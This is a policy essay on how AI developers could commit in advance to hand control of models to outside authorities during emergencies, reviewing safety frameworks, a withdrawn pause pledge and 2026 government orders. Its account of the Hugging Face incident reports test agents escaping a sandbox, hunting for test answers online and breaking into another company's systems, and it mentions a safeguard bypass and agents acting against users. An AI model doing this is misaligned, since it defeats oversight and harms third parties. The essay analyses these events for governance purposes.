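# Designing developer commitments to hand control to outside authorities during AI emergencies

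## What it means to hand over control in an AI emergency

A handover of control transfers a specific decision about an AI system, such as whether a model may keep running, from the company that developed it to an outside authority. That authority might be a regulator, a minister, a court, a state official or an independent panel. A developer makes an advance commitment when it promises, before any emergency, to accept a handover if stated conditions arise. The condition that starts the handover is called the trigger.

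Handing over control in an AI emergency mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and largely decide for themselves what to train, who gets access and when to switch a model off. There is little law on stopping a model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. A government that wants to intervene may therefore have to use powers created for other purposes. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

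### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

Two kinds of emergency could justify a handover, and the first is loss of control. A report from the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines this as a situation where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Both the failure of oversight and the consequences are matters of degree. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs.

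The phrase "loss of control" appears in a California statute, a bill before the US Senate, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and some developers' safety policies, yet Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no shared understanding of it that a policymaker could act on. If a developer promised to cede a decision "upon loss of control" without defining the term, its lawyers and the regulator could interpret the promise quite differently.

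The other kind is catastrophic misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to do harm on a very large scale. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give as examples a small group that engineers a pathogen with AI's help and plotters who combine propaganda, faked recordings of leaders and cyberattacks to topple a government. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) illustrates both kinds of emergency with a data centre that authorities might need to shut down, either because a rogue AI is running in it or because an attacker is using an AI there for a large cyberattack.

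In a misuse emergency, the authority may only need to cut off certain users or repair a safeguard, since the model is still doing what people tell it. After a loss of control, the authority has to stop the system itself and find any copies, and it cannot assume that the system will comply. Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system could get around an attempt to interrupt it.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

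A case from July 2026 illustrates how confusing the early days can be. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, using software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. According to OpenAI's technical report that August, on 8 July the agents exploited a flaw in software inside the sandbox, reached the internet and began looking for the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

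Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, when its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged it. The company contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, the company still did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating after an alert about new activity inside its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, shared findings with Hugging Face and linked the agents to the break-in, nine days after it began. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

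OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. On 27 June, its on-call staff traced suspicious network traffic to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to halt the run. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the sandbox's package software, and the responders shut that software down. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

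The agents did modest damage, obtaining credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. By RAND's definition, oversight had failed and the consequences were unintended, but they were far from catastrophic. The gaps in what each company knew matter more for a handover. Hugging Face knew of the attack but could not name the model. OpenAI, which had the model, did not know that its own agents were responsible until four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Until 20 July, an official with full legal power to order a shutdown would not have known where to send the order.

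Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents from 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

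### Which decisions, and how much of each

"Control" of a model covers at least four decisions, and a developer can cede one and keep the others.

A developer deploys a model externally when it supplies the model to customers, and internally when it uses the model for its own research, testing and other work. A regulator with authority only over releases would have had no power over the model that drove most of the Hugging Face break-in, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. This was not an isolated case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally and in May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts.

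Training is also a separate decision, because a developer can keep training a model that nobody is using yet. Custody of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so an order to switch it off has little effect if the copies stay where they were.

OpenAI took these steps separately in its own clean-up. By 23 July it had shut down the known workloads of the prototype's model family and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model to produce output) for the prototype and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed earlier. If the developer needed several days to find everything, an outsider working from a vaguely worded order would probably do worse.

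A developer can also hand over each decision to a different degree. At the low end, the developer only notifies the authority of what it has found or plans to do. The US executive order of June 2026 goes slightly further by asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models up to thirty days before wider release, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The company still decides whether to release.

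Under consultation, the developer must hear the authority's view before acting but may go against it. In practice, advice can be hard to distinguish from a command. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request, although Perez notes that the request was based on voluntary agreements.

Obedience is a larger step, in which the authority decides and the developer carries out the decision. Anthropic did this with the June order, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require it when the Homeland Security Secretary orders a shutdown, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026). The developer's engineers still operate the machines, so the authority depends on their skill and candour. In the most complete handover, the authority runs the system itself or takes possession of the weights. The clearest examples of this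 come from outside AI, when public authorities take over failing banks.

Handing over more control is not always safer. An agency without the staff to operate a frontier model gains little from holding it, and could make an emergency worse. Stopping a model also harms people if hospitals or payment systems have come to rely on it. A sensible arrangement might well combine different degrees of control. For example, a developer could agree to obey an outside authority on internal and external deployment during an emergency, but only to consult it on whether to resume training.

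### Why promise before the emergency

The most obvious reason to agree on triggers in advance is that emergencies leave little time for decisions. Wilkinson and colleagues make this point and want governments to establish crisis powers with trigger conditions before a crisis begins. Participants in the exercises behind RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* included pre-agreed escalation thresholds among their priorities. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would escalate some events immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little time to intervene. These events include the theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices cross a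 level set in calm conditions. OpenAI's on-call staff appear to have had no such threshold to consult on 27 June, since the technical report mentions none.

The law offers no quick substitute for the developer's cooperation. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that if the United States concluded tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its operator and its electricity had to be cut, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut it fast enough. Unless private firms acted voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even a successful order might fail to stop the system, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A developer that has agreed to stop its system, and has rehearsed doing so, removes much of that delay.

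A developer's incentives also change as its financial commitments grow. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Every week without its best model is expensive for a company in that position. Its managers will be tempted to find reasons why the present case is not the one they had in mind when they signed. They can judge the terms more calmly before they know what a stop will cost.

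Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company can slow its own work but not its rivals', and that one that pauses alone risks falling years behind without making anybody safer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints on capability, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Competitors can't rely much on endorsements. They could rely more on a commitment that set the same trigger for every signatory and had an outsider apply it, though only among those who signed. Amodei regards the perceived need to stay ahead of China as a limit on how far companies in democracies can slow down.

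A serious objection to handing over control is that the authority may be wrong or may abuse the power. In June the US government pointed to a method of bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's models but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". A developer that had promised to obey any order would have given up that argument in advance. This risk seems a good reason to commit only on narrow terms with a route for appeal, but a weaker reason to make no commitment at all.

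These benefits all disappear if the developer can withdraw the promise when the time comes to keep it. Keeping the promise is easy in quiet times and so proves little. The promise matters only in the rare periods when the developer would rather break it. If the developer can revoke it then, regulators and competitors should plan as though it did not exist. The safety policies that developers publish today have this weakness. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, and some observers thought the new version weakened several of its promises. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), nobody outside the company had the standing to contest the change, ask for reasons or impose a penalty.

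A revocable promise still has some use, because a company cannot quietly drop rules it has published. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat publication as a first step that any laboratory can take alone. Their next step is a contract, which gives an outsider control over the stop, followed by a law, which makes the arrangement last.

### Five questions for any handover

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have called for AI kill switches without making clear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when using them would be right. Compliance and the return of control raise two more questions. All five apply to any arrangement for emergency control, whether it concerns a model, a bank or a fleet of aircraft.

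1. What triggers the handover? It could be a measured threshold, an event on a list or an official's judgement, and somebody has to be in a position to notice it.
2. Who decides? The body that declares the emergency need not be the one that then takes control.
3. What does the developer cede? The answer has to name the decision and the degree, for instance obedience on internal deployment.
4. How does anyone check compliance? An outsider cannot see from the street whether a copy of a model is still running.
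5. How does control return? None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey gives a complete account of when operation may resume.

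## What AI developers have promised or agreed to so far

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise in their published safety frameworks to delay or stop work under certain conditions, but each company judges for itself whether those conditions hold and keeps the final decision about a model. Outsiders have gained some influence in other ways. Two state attorneys general obtained terms from OpenAI in 2025, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary federal review of new models before release. Neither arrangement fully commits a developer in advance to give up control in an emergency, although OpenAI came close to handing over control in practice when it responded to a federal request in June 2026.

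### Promises in the safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The latest published versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. All three began as voluntary, but California, New York and the EU have since started to require frontier developers to publish some kind of framework. OpenAI addresses those laws in a separate document (OpenAI, 2026) that builds on its *Preparedness Framework*.

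| Developer | Who makes the final decision | Who inside the company can check it | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision that leans heavily on comparisons with rivals | Reviewers comment on some risk reports; a third party checks about once a year that Anthropic followed its procedures |
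| OpenAI | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The board can reverse the decision | Third parties test models and safeguards when OpenAI thinks it warranted |
| Google | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Google names no one | Google aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

OpenAI's promise is the bluntest. It sorts dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement into two levels, High and Critical. A Critical model opens a new route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so the promise covers training as well as release. An internal Safety Advisory Group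 makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without them.

OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as it announces the change, finds that overall risk does not rise meaningfully and stays more protective than the rival. In the same revision, it gave safety drills a lower priority, preferring to test its safeguards continuously by attacking them. A company that decides alone may have little need for drills, but a handover would require them because two organisations would have to act together at short notice.

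Google makes no comparable promise to stop training. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google's governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable before external deployment. The same rule covers high-risk internal deployment of models that can speed up AI research. To keep developing the model, Google only has to judge that it protects the model weights well enough, which it may do by comparing itself with other companies that have similar models.

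Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until it does at least as well. Neither promise covers the case where rivals are close behind and some of them are careless, which looks like the ordinary state of the industry. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can still pause whenever it sees fit, which Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April after readers asked for clearer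 wording.

The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In February 2026 Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. By July the company had rewritten it twice. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. Under the July wording, progress at a constant rate does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic had reasons for each revision, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but nobody outside the company had a say in where it was set. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic may publish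 a new version on the day it takes effect, so an outsider relying on the old one might get no notice.

### The pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's earlier policy was firmer. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it defined capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its protections, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pause did not depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

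One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

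The second reason was that Anthropic had hoped reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but found that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old policy by defining the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

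These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic withdrew the commitment because it expected this situation to arise, though it acknowledged in the policy that it had not yet done so.

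Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regarded this as a broken promise. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, one reader argued that Anthropic could have made its promise conditional on what its rivals did from the start, but had instead made an unconditional promise, and people had relied on it as such.

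The critics have a point, but the earlier policy did affect Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company turned on the stricter safeguards that the policy required against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It did this as a precaution, while still uncertain that the model had crossed the policy's threshold, and found the burden reasonable. It then withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have been ruinous, as one would expect of a developer free to revoke it.

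The difficulty of measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold makes triggers harder to draft. If the company that trained the model cannot tell after months of testing, an official reading the same results is unlikely to do better. A trigger based on an observable event, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, would avoid part of this problem, but it would take effect only after something had gone wrong.

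### How OpenAI applied its own rule

Within eighteen months of promising to halt at the Critical level, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

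OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let other work continue. It had also stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then resumed on a smaller scale (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It held back larger training runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its own safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

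Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI writes the standard. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, and most of the text dated from 2023. A strict reader could say that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra in the meantime, while OpenAI could answer that it had stopped the dangerous part and fixed it.

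OpenAI did have evidence of improvement. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, went after the targets in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59%. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests and wanted to sell the model. The company said it would also have government agencies and some safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, but it did not give them a vote on the release.

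There was also a dispute about when the trigger had been met. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in late July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident itself might have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not confirm this and later called Astra the first model it had placed at that level. The experts could publish their reading of the framework, but only OpenAI's reading affected what the company did.

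### The OpenAI Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

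This clause goes further than any safety framework in one respect, since OpenAI would stop competing and help another developer instead. But no public authority would be involved. OpenAI itself would decide whether the other project was close enough and safety-conscious, when it had a strong commercial reason to say no. A rival could hardly bring a claim on such wording. The clause still has some use as a model because it defines its trigger in terms of probability and time, which few later commitments do.

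### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could therefore have challenged the plan in court, but they let it proceed in return for conditions. Delaware's Kathy Jennings set out hers in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

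Under the Delaware conditions, OpenAI's nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

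This arrangement is stronger than anything in the safety frameworks. A body that does not answer to the chief executive can stop a release, and OpenAI cannot quietly abolish that body, because a state official would hear about the change beforehand and could go to court. Anthropic faced no similar check when it dropped its pause commitment in a day.

Under the Delaware terms, the attorney general can insist that the committee exists and keeps its powers, but cannot tell it what to decide about a model. Most of the committee's members may also sit on the company's board. The committee's most explicit power is over releases, so it would not have covered the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The committee could presumably have demanded other measures for that model if it had known in time.

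### Review before release under Executive Order 14409

The federal government's main arrangement with developers dates from 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

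A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and works with those officials to choose the partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example of such partners. The access period therefore comes before the first limited release, which may be well before the public one. The Congressional Research Service also describes earlier agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI arranged to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release.

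The president did not give officials any power to act on what they find. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If the reviewers discovered on day 29 that a model could disable a power grid, they could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but they would need some other law to compel it. The arrangement is therefore near the notification end of the scale from notification to full control.

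In July, the Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the president had provided no new money. The framework was due on 1 August, but the administration still had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a company that signed up could still share its models with foreign governments.

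Conner calls this a licensing system in practice, and there is a fair case for that. A review is voluntary only if a company can refuse it without repercussions. About ten days after the order, the government used export controls against Anthropic, which showed every other developer that officials had a much harsher tool available. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how that episode might affect companies' compliance. Developers may well treat a request as a condition of doing business.

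An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, receive a decision and usually appeal against a refusal. Developers under the government's framework may face a similar burden without those protections. Because the framework is unpublished, the public cannot tell whether the government has asked too much or too little of them.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

In June, officials asked OpenAI to limit access to its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. They had concluded that its abilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The review framework did not exist yet. The request rested on earlier voluntary agreements, and OpenAI had no legal duty to comply.

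OpenAI complied anyway, under protest. It delayed the full rollout and divided the model into tiers with restricted access, Nolan reports, and by late July it had released GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan describes the company as "forced" to comply. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a company can feel forced by a request it could lawfully refuse.

Of all the arrangements so far, this one comes closest to handing over a decision, in this case whether to deploy externally. An outside authority said what should happen, and the developer complied within weeks, against its own preference. But no published document defined the trigger or explained how OpenAI could contest the finding, and nobody had set a date or a test for ending the restrictions. The arrangement also worked with a company that was not in crisis and had a product to launch. A developer that was fighting for its survival or doubted the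 officials' motives might have refused.

### Plans for stopping together

Researchers had proposed more orderly arrangements years earlier. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett designed a scheme for frontier developers with five steps:

1. Developers, or evaluators working with them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
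3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
4. They analyse the dangerous capability and put safety measures in place.
5. They resume only when they have met set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run a coordinated pause. Developers could take part voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement with one another. They could all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any member's model failed its tests, or a legislature could make the procedure compulsory. The shared auditor comes close to an outside authority, because a single body would apply the same test to every member. Alaga and Schuett recognised that competition law might block agreements among rivals. That concern remains relevant, since chatbot subscribers sued several developers in September 2026 over their leaders' support for a slowdown, according to the Associated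 Press.

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) began with commitments by individual companies. A developer making an if-then commitment agrees to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if those protections are not ready. One of Karnofsky's examples was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The approach was attractive because people who disagreed about how soon such a model would arrive could still agree on what to do when it did, and because it would not burden developers until the danger was real. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary commitments would give companies practice and later lead to regulation.

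Anthropic's first policy followed this form, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some of the hoped-for regulation also passed. Laws now require companies to publish frameworks, but they mostly oblige companies to describe their plans. No binding arrangement has required all developers to pause when one finds something dangerous, and by 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its own commitment to pause was unworkable unless other developers did the same.

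On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signers Nolan lists include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They were most concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control.

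The signers did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" and that they wanted the option of one later, backed by a third party. The signers did not specify who that third party would be, what would trigger a slowdown or whether companies would have to obey. They signed as individuals, so the statement does not commit their employers to anything.

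The signers who run these companies could stop work they think is too dangerous, but the usual argument against this is that a company stopping alone would only lose ground to less cautious rivals. Experts told Nolan that the laboratories therefore wanted neutral rules that applied to everyone at once, with a way to check that a slowdown was real. Google similarly recommends very strong security for models that could fully automate AI research, but says the whole field has to adopt it. Anthropic goes further and thinks the best solution is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide whether each company's case for safety was good enough.

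The reply is persuasive for a long halt to training, because a year's pause by one careful company might well let others take the lead. It is much weaker for the kind of emergency that a handover is meant to cover. If a model has escaped its sandbox and is attacking another company, competition is no reason to leave it running, and shutting it down for two weeks would not decide which company leads. OpenAI paused frontier training for two weeks that summer, and in early September it still released the most capable model it had ever deployed broadly. A developer could therefore promise on its own to obey an outside authority during a short emergency, and make any promise about longer pauses depend on what its competitors do.

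## The US government's orders to Anthropic in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. It was the first known case of a government taking control of a deployed frontier model away from its developer. Anthropic had made no advance commitment to accept such an order, and the department relied on export law, which had never before governed access to an AI model. The restrictions lasted 18 days.

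Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models, and had blacklisted the company when it refused. Some observers suspected that the June order continued that dispute. Together, the two disputes are the best available evidence on whether a government would misuse the power to stop models.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a limited group of organisations for finding and fixing software flaws.

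Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement took effect immediately and applied "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs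 on top AI models* (2026).

The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that customers sign up with little more than an email address. They can also easily disguise their location. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

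Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

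### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Lutnick wrote in his second letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not elaborate, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted. Anthropic published four commitments of its own when the controls ended:

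1. It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test both the models and the safeguards before broad release.
2. It will quickly investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for testing.
3. It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
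4. It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic described these commitments, which mostly involve access and notification, as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Anthropic did not promise to obey a future order to stop, and the commitments include no trigger for such an order and no procedure for contesting it. If Amazon's researchers found another bypass, the government and Anthropic would know each other better but would be no closer to agreeing on what should happen next.

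### How an export order reached a hosted model

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian products that also have military uses. Lutnick's order combined several parts of that system:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department its authority. One section lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. A branch of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Under one of them, it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
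3. BIS can impose that requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would need.
4. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.
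5. Lutnick applied all this to access. If a foreign national's use of Fable 5 counted as a release of controlled technology, every such use required a licence.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has regularly used "is informed" letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It had not previously used one to bar every foreigner in the world from a product that had been free of export restrictions.

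### Whether the order was lawful

The government's case is strongest for the model weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and customers only send prompts and receive answers over the internet. A control on the weights alone would therefore have affected only foreign employees who handle them.

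To apply its orders to customers, the government needed another legal theory. It could argue that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Under this theory, banning all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter named the models, not any particular kind of answer.

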